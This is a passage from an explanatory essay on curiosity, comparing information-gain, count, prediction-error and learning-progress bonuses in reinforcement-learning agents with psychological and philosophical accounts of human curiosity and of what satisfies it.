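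Suppose the potential is −H, so that situations are more promising when the agent is less uncertain. The shaping reward is then Hₜ − γHₜ₊₁. When γ = 1, this is exactly the gain bonus, as Lidayan and colleagues note. When γ is below 1, the two differ slightly:

Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁ = (Hₜ − γHₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Hₜ₊₁

The gain bonus is therefore a shaping reward plus a small penalty for remaining uncertainty. In the box example, the shaping reward adds up to 1 no matter when the agent opens the box. If the agent opens it immediately, it receives the full amount in one step. If it opens the box three steps later, it receives 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 while it waits and 0.729 when it opens the box, which also adds up to 1.

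The agent therefore prefers to find out sooner only because of the penalty. An agent with only the shaping reward would have no lasting preference between opening the box and leaving it shut. The shaping reward might still help it learn its task faster, but the task would determine whether the ball's colour was worth knowing.

### Discovering a new question

So far the agent has had a fixed set of hypotheses. Now suppose it has already opened the first box, and a curtain in the room hides a second box whose existence it has never considered. When it pulls back the curtain, it gains a new question and 1 bit of uncertainty about the ball in the second box. It can open that box at the next step.

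Leaving the curtain closed earns 0 under every scheme. If the agent opens the curtain and then the box, the penalty is −1, because the agent spends one step not knowing the colour. The gain bonus is −1 when the question appears and +1 one step later, for a discounted total of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. An agent that has learned what curtains usually hide would therefore leave this one closed under either reward.

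A designer could instead reward reductions in uncertainty without penalizing increases. Drawing the curtain and opening the box then yields a total reward of 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, so the agent benefits from discovering a question it can answer.

In this respect, people seem more like an agent that is rewarded only for reductions. Golman and Loewenstein describe a bird-watcher who would rather learn the name of a songbird she had never noticed than remain unaware of it. They conclude that opening an unpleasant gap and immediately closing it "need not be zero sum", because people value having both the question and the answer. This claim rests on introspection, since an experimenter can't easily ask people whether they want to become aware of a question without making them aware of it. But people who buy crosswords pay for dozens of questions they didn't have before, which would be strange if unanswered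 questions were only unpleasant.

Rewarding only reductions in uncertainty has a familiar problem, because an agent could keep earning the bonus by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the ball's colour. The ordinary gain bonus removes this incentive, because forgetting the colour subtracts 1 bit and relearning it adds back only a discounted bit.

A designer can avoid both problems by rewarding only new records. Lidayan and colleagues tried this with a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to escape from a valley. When they rewarded the car for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. When the potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far (smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky swings), rolling back reduced its reward only slightly, and it learned to reach the goal sooner. A designer could similarly base a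 curiosity bonus on the lowest uncertainty the agent has reached so far about each question. The agent would then earn a bonus for the second box but not for relearning a forgotten colour.

### What behaviour can reveal

If an agent behaves optimally and its questions are fixed, we can't tell from watching it open boxes whether its reward is a gain bonus or a penalty. The same problem affects experiments on animals. Nagel reports that octopuses explored plastic toys as often when they were full as when they were hungry, so hunger wasn't driving them. But exploring the toys may have relieved a lack of information or provided the pleasure of learning, and the octopuses could have behaved the same way in either case.

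The curtain is a better test, because an agent that avoids questions it could easily answer behaves as if uncertainty were penalized. But the test still doesn't distinguish that penalty from the ordinary gain bonus.

The gain bonus and the penalty can lead to different behavior if the agent can leave. Suppose the box has a lock that takes three steps to undo, and the agent can leave the room at any time, which ends the run and all further rewards. Staying to open the box earns 0.729 under the gain bonus and −2.71 under the penalty, while leaving at once earns 0 under either, so the agent stays under the bonus but leaves under the penalty. The earlier equivalence depended on the penalty continuing for as long as the agent remained uncertain, but leaving stops the penalty without answering the question.

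People can similarly leave a question by thinking about something else. If curiosity were only an unpleasant lack, a visitor who had to wait half an hour to open the box should gladly take a pill that made her forget it. If she refuses because she wants to see the ball, she wants more than relief. If she accepts, she may still have wanted the answer, but not enough to put up with the wait.

These tests measure how an agent's choices depend on its uncertainty, not whether uncertainty feels bad to it. The two groups in Noordewier and van Dijk's study were equally curious, and the researchers learned only by asking that participants felt worse before a long wait. A programmer can find a penalty in an agent's code, but the minus sign is no evidence of discomfort. If the questions are fixed, she could replace the penalty with a gain bonus without changing the agent's best behaviour.

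## Specific curiosity and the search for novelty

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne called exploration *specific* when its purpose is to learn something in particular, and *diversive* when its purpose is to relieve boredom or increase stimulation. A visitor who refuses a pill that would make her forget the sealed box wants to learn one particular thing, the colour of the ball, while another visitor might press every button in the room only because she is bored. Berlyne (1966) recalled in *Curiosity and Exploration* that psychologists had mostly ignored exploration until about fifteen years earlier, and that the discovery of how common and powerful it was in higher animals was a problem for the theories of motivation then in use.

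Berlyne also distinguished *perceptual* curiosity, which we relieve by perceiving something, from *epistemic* curiosity, which we relieve by gaining knowledge. This distinction is independent of the one between specific and diversive curiosity, although some later questionnaires treat specific and diversive curiosity as two kinds of epistemic curiosity. A visitor who glimpses something reddish through a crack in the lid and wants a clear look has specific perceptual curiosity. If she wants to work out the lamp's rule, she has specific epistemic curiosity. Pressing buttons for the lights and clicks shows diversive perceptual curiosity, and opening an encyclopedia at random when bored shows diversive epistemic curiosity.

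### Is a search for stimulation curiosity?

Berlyne doubted that diversive exploration was a form of curiosity. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, quote his remark that it seemed "to be motivated by factors quite different from curiosity". Other psychologists later began to use the term "diversive curiosity", but Loewenstein shared Berlyne's doubt. A bored visitor who turns to a lamp for stimulation illustrates the reason for it, since loud music would suit her just as well, even if she knew every note and learned nothing from it.

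Other researchers use the word "curiosity" more broadly. The psychologist Reinhard Pekrun extends the idea of an information gap to the knowledge someone could gain by exploring with no particular aim, and Noordewier and van Dijk also count "wide-ranging or diversive gaps" among those that trigger curiosity. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) say that curiosity drives people and animals to explore whatever seems new, puzzling or strange. Their examples include monkeys that look longer at new images than at familiar ones, and babies who prefer a toy car that has apparently passed through a solid wall to an ordinary toy. A taste for new sights could explain the monkeys' behaviour, but the babies have something more specific to find out, namely how the car got through the wall.

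Part of the disagreement arises because "diversive" covers two motives. The bored visitor wants stimulation, whether or not she learns from it. The encyclopedia reader wants to learn something, though she doesn't mind what, so a book she knew by heart would be no use to her. It seems right to call the reader curious and the bored visitor merely restless. But Haziza's definition requires a question that the curious person wants to answer, and the reader has none until she finds an entry that interests her. Haziza could reply that she has a very broad question, such as "What is in this book?" The motoric view doesn't need this reply, because it doesn't require a question.

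### Thinking about an unknown thing

Suppose Sherlock Holmes examines Smith's body and concludes that one person killed him. He can now think of that person as "the murderer of Smith" without knowing who it is. Inan calls a term *inostensible* for someone who doesn't know what it refers to. The term becomes less inostensible as Holmes gains more experience of the murderer. If Holmes is curious about whether Jones did it, the inostensible item is a whole sentence, "Jones is the murderer", and he doesn't know whether it is true.

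The visitor's inostensible term is "the colour of the ball in the box". She builds it from concepts she already has, such as colour, ball and box. It refers to either red or blue, but she doesn't know which.

Specific curiosity seems to need something like this description because it determines what would count as finding out. Without it, nothing would make her search end when she sees the ball rather than when she sees the lamp. The description also helps her plan. Ady and colleagues point out that there are often several ways to learn the same thing. She could open the box or ask someone who has already looked, and these two routes have the description in common. Unlike a planner's list of hypotheses, a description works even when nobody could list the possible answers, as with "the rule the lamp follows".

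Whether an animal can have such a description is disputed. Ady and colleagues report that Inan, in his 2012 book, credited animals and infants with only an instinctive search for novelty or sensation, although he later allowed for "proto-curiosity". They think it hasty to assume that a creature lacks any concept it can't communicate. If a thought as simple as *what that is* counts as a description, a rat sniffing a strange object might have one too.

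### Five properties

Ady and colleagues don't try to define specific curiosity. They list five of its properties that they think would be useful to a machine, and illustrate them with someone who keeps returning to a bookshop for mystery novels:

- *Directedness towards inostensible referents.* A curious reader takes steps to find out the particular thing she doesn't know, such as who did it.
- *Cessation when satisfied.* Once she knows, curiosity no longer drives her to read that page.
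- *Voluntary exposure.* She seeks out situations that will make her curious, so she goes back to the shop for another mystery.
- *Transience.* Her curiosity ends if something distracts her. A magazine headline at the till may grip her until she has paid, and then she forgets it.
- *Coherent long-term learning.* Over the years, curiosity leads her towards unknowns that connect with what she already knows and values.

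These properties depend on separating the situation that makes someone curious from the one that satisfies her curiosity. Seeing the sealed box makes her curious about the ball's colour but can't show her what it is.

The evidence for the five properties is uneven. For directedness, Ady and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and told people that the answer was in the stairwell. More people then took the stairs. They found little research that tests cessation, though it sounds obvious. In one study, people who had seen a blurred picture reported less curiosity if they were then shown the clear version. In four experiments on voluntary exposure, most participants chose not to be teased with missing information, even though they would soon have received the information. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn to enjoy such teasing through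 repeated good experiences with, say, crosswords, and that the experiments were too unfamiliar to bring out this preference.

Transience is the most doubtful requirement. People who had failed to solve a puzzle did more to get the solution if it was offered immediately than if it was offered 24 hours later. That shows curiosity often fades, but Friedman thinks it can last a lifetime. The owner of the envelope on the hall table stays curious for days, presumably despite many distractions. Ady and colleagues also give a practical reason for transience, which is that a machine needs some way to give up on questions it could never answer, such as where the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth is.

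### An agent with a target

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It lives on a grid of 11 by 11 cells and can stay put or move sideways, up or diagonally up. When it leaves the top of the grid, it returns to the middle of the bottom row. The centre cell plays the part of the bookshop:

1. Whenever the agent enters the centre cell, a hand-written rule declares it curious and picks a *target* at random from nine cells near the top.
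2. The agent has a perfect map, from which it calculates a temporary value for every cell. The values are negative and get lower with distance from the target, so the agent reaches the target directly by always moving to the highest one.
3. At the target, the program deletes the target and the temporary values, and the agent is no longer curious.
4. The agent also has lasting values, which guide it when it isn't curious, apart from some random moves. They all start at 0, and there is no task reward.

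After each move from cell *x* to cell *x′*, the agent updates its lasting value V as follows:

V(x) ← V(x) + 0.01 × [0.9 V(x′) − V(x) − V_temporary(x)]

Suppose all lasting values are still 0 and a cell's temporary value is −3. The bracket is then 0 − 0 + 3 = 3, so the cell's lasting value rises to 0.03. Cells the agent passes through while curious therefore gain value, and cells farther from the target gain more. The centre cell gains value on every visit, whereas the target keeps changing. Ady and colleagues say they chose this rule by intuition rather than from theory.

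Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps each, the agent learned to go directly from the bottom row to the centre cell, where it became curious. That cell ended up with the highest lasting value, while the values of the possible targets, which satisfied its curiosity, stayed near 0.

Ady and colleagues then removed one property at a time. Without directedness, the agent reached an average of only 1.2 targets per run, and none in nearly half the runs. Its curiosity stayed active, so whatever path it happened to take kept gaining value and the agent kept repeating it. Without cessation, it went to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the run. Without the learning-rule change that produces voluntary exposure, it still went directly to each target, but it found the centre cell only by chance and reached about 54 targets per run, far fewer than the full agent. Replacing the negative temporary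 values with positive ones made little difference, much as a penalty for uncertainty and a bonus for reducing it can favour the same behaviour.

Directedness and cessation were written into the program, and the agent learned only the preference for the centre cell, so the results are less surprising than they may sound. That preference was also fragile. In a grid 101 columns wide, where leaving the top no longer returned the agent to a fixed cell, one agent visited the centre cell twice and then got stuck in an area it had crossed on the way to an earlier target.

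A more basic problem is that the agent has a perfect map, so it learns nothing about the world by reaching a target. Unlike the visitor, who has a description of something unknown, the agent has only a destination, like a messenger sent to a new address each time he calls at the office. The prototype shows how the three properties can work together, but it lacks the inostensible concept that the first property requires.

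### Scoring the bonuses

Ordinary bonus-driven agents, by contrast, often have something to learn but no target. To compare them on all five properties, suppose the sealed box is locked and its key hangs in the corridor. A shop down the corridor also supplies a new sealed box every day, again with a red or blue ball inside.

| Property | Count bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Information-gain bonus |
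|---|---|---|---|
| Directedness | No | No | Only if the agent plans ahead |
| Cessation | No, a second look still earns 0.71 | At the box, but not at the coin machine | Yes |
| Voluntary exposure | Fades as boxes become familiar | Yes, but to coin machines as well | Yes, but perhaps not to new kinds of question |
| Transience | No | No | No |
| Coherent long-term learning | No | No | No |

The scores for cessation describe the bonus itself, and an agent's habits can outlast its bonus. Voluntary exposure depends on whether the agent keeps going back to the shop. If the agent counts every box as the same kind of thing, opening the hundredth box earns a count bonus of only 0.1, although the colour of its ball is as uncertain as the first ball's was. Prediction error and information gain stay high for each new box, as long as the hypotheses are about the ball in that particular box. Places that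 lead to a bonus also gain value, so the agent learns to visit the shop. But the ordinary information-gain bonus can also discourage an agent from pursuing new questions, as with the box behind the curtain.

None of the three bonuses depends on attention, so they stay the same if an alarm calls the agent away for an hour. If Friedman is right about lasting curiosity, this is not a serious fault. The bonuses also give no extra reward for what connects with the agent's existing knowledge. The count bonus is highest for whatever is least familiar, and the information-gain bonus rewards the same amount of information equally on any subject.

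### The bonus or the agent?

In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) compared bonuses on a set of simple tasks that she calls Curiosity Bandits. She changed only the bonus and kept the learning algorithm and the environment the same, to help find out whether the bonus was responsible for a failure.

A prediction-error agent with the prototype's machinery would pick the least predictable outcome in the room as its target, go directly to it and then drop it. It may well pick the coin machine, drop it after one flip and then pick it again. Better machinery wouldn't help, because the fault is in the bonus. The count agent's second look at the ball is also due to its bonus.

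Even with the information-gain bonus, an agent that receives it only after the outcome may never fetch the key, and it may keep opening a box whose contents it has already seen. This repetition is especially likely if the agent keeps track of where it is but not of what it has found out, because it then can't distinguish the time before it looked from the time after. Ady and colleagues attribute part of the problem to describing situations without including what the learner knows. Curiosity aims to change that knowledge, and returning to the same box doesn't restore the learner's earlier ignorance.

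A planner that looks several steps ahead avoids both failures. It fetches the key the first time and stops seeking the box once it has seen the ball. It doesn't need to store a separate target, because its 50–50 uncertainty about the colour persists while it is in the corridor and keeps the box worth returning to. A planner that looks only one step ahead expects no information from picking up the key, so it never picks it up.

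Exploring agents can lose track of places in a similar way. An agent may use up the bonus near the entrance to an unexplored area and wander off, with no bonus left to draw it back. Research on *Go-Explore*, a family of exploration programs, calls this *detachment*. These programs store promising places and return to them before exploring further, which fixes the memory problem but doesn't change what counts as interesting.

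But even a good planner is not curious about the ball in particular. If it can either open the box, for 1 bit, or turn over one of four different cards, for 2 bits, it will turn over the card, whereas a visitor curious about the ball would open the box. By this test all three bonuses are diversive. Agents with a count or prediction-error bonus resemble the bored visitor, who wants something new or surprising to happen. An agent with an information-gain bonus resembles the encyclopedia reader, who wants to learn something or other.

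A designer could make the planner's exploration specific by rewarding only information about whether the ball is red or blue. The planner would then refuse the card, but it could never become curious about anything else. To move from one specific question to another, an agent would have to notice unknowns for itself and choose among them, which Ady and colleagues used a hand-written rule to do. They see a possible first step in *IMAGINE*, a 2020 system by Cédric Colas and colleagues that invents new goals by recombining descriptions of goals it has already encountered. The visitor similarly arrives at "the colour of the ball in the box" by combining concepts she already has. She also has to recognise that she doesn't know what the description refers to, and care about that more than about the cards.

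## Learning progress and compression progress as definitions of curiosity

A visitor who keeps pressing the lamp's button predicts the result badly at first and then improves. Schmidhuber has argued since 1991 that a curious agent seeks this improvement. Bonuses for novelty, prediction error and information gain don't directly measure it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) defines curiosity as the desire to create or discover data with a regularity that the observer doesn't know yet but can learn. The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built a similar idea, *learning progress*, into robots that explore as infants do.

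### From errors to improvements

Schmidhuber's 1990 agents earned a reward in proportion to their prediction errors. This assumed that a predictor improves where its errors are high, which he later called optimistic because it doesn't always happen. In 1991 he added a second model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, and he made this forecast the agent's reward. Noise pushed the predictor in all directions but changed it little in the long run. The second model could learn this, so the agent no longer had an incentive to seek out noise.

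In its simplest form, learning progress is the previous error minus the current one. Let the error be the probability that the agent's world model gave to the outcome that did not happen. The agent might then get these results:

| Press or look | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress | Coin: error | Coin: progress | Box: error | Box: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
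| 2nd | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learning-progress reward for the lamp is largest at the third press, where the error falls fastest, whereas a prediction-error bonus is largest at the first. Total progress always equals the first error minus the last, so the lamp and the box yield 0.5 each and the coin machine yields nothing. The box's error falls in a single drop, which this simple formula registers only at the second look, when the agent tests its new prediction.

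### The leaf and the white wall

When a robot turns from a fluttering leaf to a white wall, its prediction errors fall steeply because the wall is easy to predict, even though the robot has learned nothing about either. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, found this flaw in earlier robots, including one that Kaplan and Oudeyer had designed. Those robots compared their recent errors with their earlier ones regardless of what they had been doing, which worked only when a robot had a single activity.

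In the room, when an agent moves from the coin machine to a lamp it has already mastered, its error falls from 0.5 to 0. That is more than twice the largest single-step drop while learning the lamp. If the designers ignore increases in error, the agent can go back and forth forever and receive a reward of 0.5 on every other step. If they subtract the increases, the agent loses 0.5 when it goes back to the coin machine, but the first switch is still rewarded even though the agent learned nothing.

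The remedy is to compare each error only with earlier errors in the same kind of situation. Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Intrinsically motivated machines* describes a robot with a predictor, which forecasts what each action will lead to, and a *metapredictor*, which tracks the predictor's errors and sorts situations into kinds to make this comparison. Errors about the lamp are then compared only with earlier errors about the lamp, so switching to it from the coin machine brings no reward.

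The robot's measured progress depends heavily on how it groups objects into kinds. If it counts the lamp and the coin machine as one kind, "things with buttons", the false progress comes back. Sealed boxes raise the opposite problem. If the robot treats them all as one kind, its error on first looking inside stays at 0.5 with each new box, so it makes no progress and loses interest.

Kaplan and Oudeyer put a four-legged robot of this design on a baby's play mat for about half a day at a time. It could turn its head, bite, hit things and make sounds. Near it were a toy elephant, a hanging toy, and an "adult" robot programmed to imitate its sounds. In a typical run, the robot began with random movements, then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, biting or hitting in all directions. Later it discovered that it could bite the elephant's ear and hit the hanging toy. Finally, it called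 to the adult robot and listened to the replies.

The sequence came from one rule, under which the robot favours whatever is currently improving fastest and drops it when the improvement stops. Nobody had programmed it to take an interest in the adult. But the designers chose the movements and the toys, and so made sure that the mat offered something to learn at several levels of difficulty.

### Saving bits

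Schmidhuber's *compression progress* replaces errors with the length of a description. Let C(model, history) be the number of bits it takes to store everything the agent has observed, including the bits for the model itself. When the agent improves its model, it receives

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Both models have to describe the same history, so looking at a white wall can't make a model seem to have improved.

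Suppose the agent has pressed the lamp's button thirty times. Without a rule, it needs one bit to record the result of each press, or 30 bits in total. If a short program stating the rule and the number of presses takes 12 bits, the agent earns a reward of 18 bits for discovering the rule. Further presses earn almost nothing, since the rule already covers them. Thirty coin flips also take 30 bits to record, but nearly all such sequences can't be described in many fewer bits, so the agent usually has nothing to discover.

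An agent can make this kind of progress without observing anything new. A visitor might write down when the lamp lit up and work out the rule that evening. Schmidhuber's agents can likewise keep working on old data, even during a kind of sleep. He also offers a version of C that takes computing time into account, so that halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. Finding a faster way to deduce what the agent could already deduce then counts as progress, whereas an ideal planner that seeks information gain has no use for it. But a reward can arrive long after the action that made it possible, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which actions to repeat.

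Unlike an information-gain bonus, compression progress also doesn't reward an agent for being misled. If a false note convinces the agent that the red ball is probably blue, the agent gets no reward, because its history so far contains only the note, and expecting a blue ball doesn't shorten the description of the note.

What counts as a regularity depends on the learner. The decimal digits of π look random to a program that only gathers statistics about which digit follows which, but a very short program can calculate them all. Schmidhuber uses the same point to explain taste in music. People tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and they dislike one so strange that they find no pattern in it. They prefer songs with patterns they are just able to learn.

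He also explains art, science and jokes as products of the same drive, and recalls grinning in the mirror each time he juggled three balls for a little longer. These examples make the theory attractive, but they also suggest that it covers more than curiosity, since someone can laugh at a joke without having been curious about how it would end.

### What predicts people's curiosity

Surprise, uncertainty and expected learning usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them people respond to. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo designed a game that partly separates them. In their first experiment, 101 adults watched miners dig in one of two mines over fifty rounds, and each dig produced gold or rocks. One mine normally gave gold 70% of the time and the other 30%. But on 30% of rounds a bandit stole any gold and left rocks, so rocks could be due to either the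 mine or the bandit. After every round, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had come.

Suppose a player knows how good each mine is. If she gets rocks from the good mine, the chance that the bandit came is 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If she gets rocks from the poor mine, it is 0.3/0.79, or about 38%. Both results leave her with nearly 1 bit of uncertainty about the bandit, but rocks from the good mine are more surprising. If she were still learning how good the mines are, finding out whether the bandit came would also teach her something about the mine.

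Liquin and colleagues calculated these quantities for an ideal learner and compared them with the ratings. Their second experiment had 99 participants and used sequences of digs that earlier players had chosen while playing for money. Taken one at a time, the quantities accounted for these shares of the variation in curiosity:

| Quantity | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the result (ignoring the bandit) | 15% | 8% |
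| Uncertainty about whether the bandit came | 16% | 27% |
| Uncertainty about how good the mine is | 3% | 2% |
| What the answer would teach about the mine | 31% | 22% |

All four quantities together explained 33% in the first experiment and 31% in the second. A model with only the second and fourth did almost as well, with 32.5% and 30%. Liquin and colleagues conclude that expected learning matters most. But a player's uncertainty about the bandit equals the amount they expect to learn about him, since the answer would remove all of it, so the results don't show which of the two descriptions is right.

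Gold proves that the bandit stayed away, so a player who gets gold has nothing to learn by asking about him. Some of the variation in the figures may therefore only show that people are less curious about a question when they already have the answer. The participants also could neither choose a mine nor look for signs of the bandit, which might have changed how curious they were.

This experiment tested what people expect to learn from a single answer. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people follow their own improvement over time. Nearly 400 people could switch freely between four guessing games over 250 rounds. The games differed in difficulty, and one was random, so nobody could learn it. The models that best fitted the choices included both people's recent success rate and how much they had recently improved.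 People used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy. Learning progress therefore seems to be one of the things that guide human exploration.

### Curious before any progress

The visitor is curious about the ball when she first sees the sealed box, before she has made any progress in learning about it. If curiosity were the reward for progress, she would become curious only when she lifted the lid, but her curiosity should end at about that point.

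Schmidhuber can reply that a curious agent seeks progress it *expects* to make. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), he imagines a world of painted boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent learns to choose unopened red ones, though it has made no progress on them yet.

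The strength of this reply depends on how the agent forms its expectations. The play-mat robot expects more progress in the kinds of situation where it has recently made progress. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) explains that the robot chooses partly at random, so it also tries activities with no record of progress. Relying on recent progress works well for the lamp, because an improvement at one press often precedes another. It fails for the box, because the agent expects no progress before opening it and expects more afterward, when nothing is left to learn.

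Newer systems make predictions about goals they haven't tried. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) is a method for language-model agents that face a very large number of possible goals described in words. The agent learns to estimate how likely it is to achieve each goal, and it measures learning progress by comparing its current estimate with an older one. Practice at one goal also changes its estimates for goals with similar meanings, including ones it has never attempted. Of the methods the researchers compared, only MAGELLAN let the agent master all of a large and changing set of goals.

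An agent like this has a reason to take up a goal before it has made any progress on it. But if expected progress is enough for the reply to work, the definition has changed. Curiosity is then a desire for future progress, much as the desire-to-know view treats it as a desire for future knowledge.

### Facts that compress nothing

People are curious about trivia, such as which president the blueberry jelly bean was made for. The answer is Ronald Reagan, but for most people this is one more fact to store, and it explains nothing else they have observed.

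The ball is a similar case. If C includes the size of the model, the agent gains nothing by learning the colour, because it saves one bit in describing what it saw but adds one bit to the model. If C left out the size of the model, the agent would gain 1 bit, but Schmidhuber points out that a model that memorised the entire history would then look perfect.

A defender could appeal to the 1995 version, in which Schmidhuber and his colleagues measured how much the learner's probabilities changed. This accounts for the example, but the measure is information gain, which also rewards the learner for believing a false note. The defender could instead say that facts tend to become useful later. A person who knows that Reagan loved jelly beans can connect two facts that used to be separate. This is a good explanation of why evolution might have made people curious about stray facts, but someone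 can be curious about Reagan's jelly beans without expecting any such connection.

### Questions nobody can answer

Someone may be curious how many birds flew over Rome on the day Julius Caesar died, even though she knows she will never find out. She expects no progress and can make none. Schmidhuber's agent would lose interest in such a question, as it does in anything that seems likely to stay incompressible.

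One reply is that she secretly hopes for an answer. People do misjudge what is learnable, as the digits of π show, but she need not be making that mistake. A better reply is that people can want what they know they can't have, and she still wants progress. If someone offered her a reliable count, she would take it. This reply seems right, and it fits Schmidhuber's wording, which makes curiosity a desire. It doesn't fit the formula, because an agent that multiplied the value of the answer by its chance of getting one would calculate a value of zero.

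Learning progress could be a good guide to what people do. Someone may be curious about a question but spend no time on it because she knows she can't make progress on it. Learning progress may therefore describe sensible exploration better than curiosity.

### Progress without interest

Learning progress doesn't require curiosity. A bored pupil who practises multiplication tables for a test can make fewer mistakes every day without any curiosity about the answers.

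Defenders reply that progress must also be rewarding for its own sake. A robot of Kaplan and Oudeyer's design meets this condition automatically, because its progress is its reward. The pupil doesn't meet it if she only wants to pass. But once the definition includes this condition, progress alone no longer defines curiosity. Progress is what a curious creature values, and the definition also needs an account of what valuing it consists in. This could be a theory of desire or an account of how investigating comes to seem attractive.

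A defender might also suspect that the pupil gets a little enjoyment from improving, but that her dislike of the test hides it. That is possible, and researchers could remove the test and see whether she ever goes back to the tables. If she never does, it would be stubborn to insist that she was curious.

### A definition and a trigger

Much of the trouble comes from using one quantity to define curiosity, to model what makes people curious at one moment and not another, and to explain what curiosity is good for. These are separate tasks. Salty food can trigger thirst, for example, but thirst is not defined as a response to salt.

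Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017), in *Motivated Cognition*, distinguish what curiosity is from what triggers it and why it evolved. They define it as "the intrinsic desire to learn or obtain information", list novelty, surprise and uncertainty among its triggers, and propose that the mechanisms behind it evolved to steer animals towards the activities where they learn most. On this account, an animal could be curious because something is new, without ever measuring its progress. Nagel, who thinks surprise can serve as curiosity's reward, also separates what curiosity aims at from what causes it. In her view, an animal doesn't need a separate measure of progress to leave the coin machine, because reinforcement learning would teach it to give up small surprises for larger ones later.

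Oudeyer and colleagues call their proposal the learning progress *hypothesis*, which holds that brains find it rewarding to improve their predictions. They add that the learner doesn't always have to measure the improvement herself, since a game or a teacher can show her how she is doing. Experiments could prove the hypothesis wrong. Evidence that people regularly preferred activities at which they had stopped improving would count against it, whereas someone who had *defined* curiosity as the pursuit of learning progress could only say that those people weren't curious.

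## What satisfies curiosity: knowledge, true belief, understanding or a better model

A visitor finds a note on the sealed box saying that the ball is blue. The ball is actually red, but she believes the note and goes to look at the lamp. She is no longer curious about the colour, yet it seems wrong to say that she got what she wanted.

What ends curiosity can therefore differ from what would satisfy it, and both can differ from what it evolved or was designed to produce. Similarly, an appetite-suppressing pill ends hunger, food satisfies it, and hunger exists because it helps keep animals alive.

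Philosophers have variously proposed that belief, true belief, knowledge or understanding satisfies curiosity. When a visitor opens the box and sees the ball, she clearly has all of these except understanding. The table shows which of them she has in some more complicated cases.

| What happens | Belief | True belief | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts a false note about the ball | Yes | No | No | No |
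| She guesses that the ball is red, becomes sure of it, and is right | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A reliable assistant tells her the lamp's rule, but not why the lamp follows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| She opens the lamp and sees how its mechanism produces the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Conviction and truth

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that curiosity aims at *perceived truth*, a conviction that one has found the truth. The visitor sees herself as just trying to find out whether the ball is blue. But Kvanvig thinks a mature science of curiosity would describe her in terms of her conviction, because she stops wanting an answer once she is convinced, whether or not her conviction amounts to knowledge. On this view, the false note satisfies her curiosity as well as a look inside the box would.

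Whitcomb replies by imagining a pill that acts on a hungry person's nerves and makes him feel nourished. He argues that the pill only seems to satisfy the person's hunger, because satisfying a desire means getting the thing desired, and hunger is a desire for nourishment. A referee suggested that the pill does satisfy hunger, and Whitcomb answers that it doesn't serve hunger's wider role of keeping people alive and healthy.

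Kvanvig could say that curiosity is more like an itch, which is satisfied by anything that stops it. But suppose the visitor later discovers that the note was false. She would probably become curious again and feel cheated. If she had only wanted to be convinced, she would have no reason to feel cheated. Conviction therefore seems to end curiosity without satisfying it. In *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, Whitcomb (2018) adds that curiosity leads to knowledge only under suitable conditions, such as a tendency to weigh evidence properly, and can otherwise lead to false belief.

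### Lucky answers

Whitcomb holds that a person satisfies her curiosity if and only if she comes to know the answer. Late at night, for example, he tends to believe the grocery store is open without checking its hours. He is sometimes right, but he never knows. He thinks something is wrong with these beliefs even when they are true, just as something is wrong when a person stops eating before getting enough nourishment.

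Someone who thinks true belief is enough to satisfy curiosity can explain the case differently. They can say that Whitcomb has been careless about evidence, but that his curiosity is satisfied on the nights when he is right. To answer this, Whitcomb needs cases in which the evidence is good.

One example is again the losing lottery ticket. If its holder believed from the odds alone that it would lose, her belief would be true and well supported. But Whitcomb thinks it would be improper for her to let that belief replace her curiosity. Investigating further would be foolish, but she should put the question aside rather than treat it as answered.

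Other cases follow a pattern made famous by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which someone has good evidence for a true belief but is right only by luck. Suppose a prankster has put a photograph of a red ball in front of the real one. The visitor opens the box, mistakes the photograph for the ball, and concludes that the ball is red. She is right, but the same photograph could have hidden a blue ball. Whitcomb's view implies that she has ended her inquiry too soon, though she has an excuse. He compares such people to a driver who goes 55 miles an hour in a 45 zone because an optical illusion makes the sign look like 55. The lottery player has no such excuse, because she can tell that she doesn't know.

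Whitcomb also appeals to science. Researchers say that they believe something but don't know it, so more research is needed. They also repeat experiments in different places and look for different kinds of evidence, which makes it less likely that they are right by luck. He sees no obvious reason why they would do this if true belief were enough to satisfy their curiosity. But a person who wants only the truth also seems to have good reason to repeat any test that might expose a mistake, because she can't tell just by reflecting whether her belief is true. The lottery is better evidence for Whitcomb's view because the player still wants to hear the result even though the risk of a mistake is already tiny.

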